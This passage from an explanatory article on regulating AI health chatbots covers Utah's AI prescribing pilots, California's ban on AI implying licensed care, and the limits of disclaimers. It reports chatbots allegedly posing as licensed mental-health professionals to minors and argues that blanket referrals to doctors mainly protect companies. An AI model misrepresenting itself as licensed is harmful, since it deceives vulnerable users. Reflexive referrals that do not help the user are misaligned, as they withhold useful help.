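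Meanwhile Utah has approved more ambitious uses. A second company, Legion Health, can renew some psychiatric drugs. In October the state allowed Nolla Health's program to write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Four days later, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that four companies had pilots and two large health systems had signed on. Mello had warned about this kind of expansion around the time Utah approved Legion. For a first prescription, the program has to recognize a disease that a clinician would already have diagnosed before a renewal.

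Officials are also considering whether an AI could eventually be given something like a doctor's license, with training, a monitored "digital residency" and continuing supervision. But a license protects patients partly because a doctor who loses it also loses a livelihood. That threat is weaker for a company, which can still sell other programs if it loses permission for one.

### Programs that call themselves doctors

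California's Assembly Bill 489, signed in October 2025, bars companies from using words or design features that imply that an AI system's care comes from a licensed health professional. Chen and colleagues note that state licensing boards can investigate and penalize companies that break the law.

The law could protect people who would trust a chatbot because it seemed to be a nurse. It does not make the advice more accurate, and a company can comply by changing the wording. Some cases will also be hard to decide. For example, Doctronic advertises "the world's #1 AI Doctor" and explains on the same page that this is not a licensed doctor. The word "Doctor" suggests a license, although "AI" indicates that no person holds one. Public Citizen considers "AI Doctor" misleading in any case, because a program has none of a doctor's professional duties.

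In December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 states and territories wrote to AI companies about deaths linked to chatbots, and warned that existing state laws might make the companies liable. The next month, according to Etkin and Joralemon, Kentucky's attorney general brought the first state lawsuit against a chatbot company, Character Technologies. The suit alleges that the company exposed children to harmful interactions, and that some of its chatbots called themselves licensed mental-health professionals while advising minors.

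These are only allegations, and they concern advice about mental health, not physical illness. But a state that sues over how a company presents its product may not have to show that a particular answer caused someone's injury. Showing that is likely to be a central difficulty for Scott Winters and for Bowen Wan's parents. A state's suit could also force a company to disclose what it knew about errors, although a court order or fine would not necessarily compensate the people who were hurt.

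### What "not medical advice" does

Companies use disclaimers for two legal purposes. The first is to keep a product out of medical device regulation by showing that they do not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. This seems to work fairly well for general chatbots. A disclaimer is less convincing when the rest of the product contradicts it, as on Doctronic's renewal page, where a notice says the service does not provide medical advice or patient care.

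The second purpose of a disclaimer is to avoid paying for injuries, and it is much less effective for this. Mortimer thought a strong warning might protect a manufacturer, as the warning on a cigarette packet could. But she thought it had to explain how to use the program safely, since users learn very little from a bare statement that something might go wrong. In the Character Technologies case, the company's terms of service did not stop the court from treating its chatbot as a product. Under the EU's new directive, companies cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. British consumer law likewise does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

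A disclaimer could still protect people if it made them more careful, but the evidence is indirect and not very promising. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5 percent had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of these users had changed their medications because of what it told them. They also cite an experiment in which lay people rated inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers. Neither study compared people who saw a disclaimer with people who did not.

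A general disclaimer that appears under advice about both a sore throat and chest pain cannot help the user decide which answer to doubt. A warning about a particular action may help more, as the Sichuan chatbot's cautions about antibiotics perhaps did, although doctors made the final decision there.

Chen and colleagues cite audits in which chatbots added more disclaimers and referrals when questions were more urgent, with differences between companies. They also report that OpenAI, in its published guidelines, told its models to direct users to licensed professionals and listed protecting the company from legal harm among the guidelines' aims. Telling everyone to see a doctor protects the company, but it may not help someone with a mild cold, who does not need one, or someone a day's travel from the nearest clinic, who needs to know whether the illness is worth the journey.
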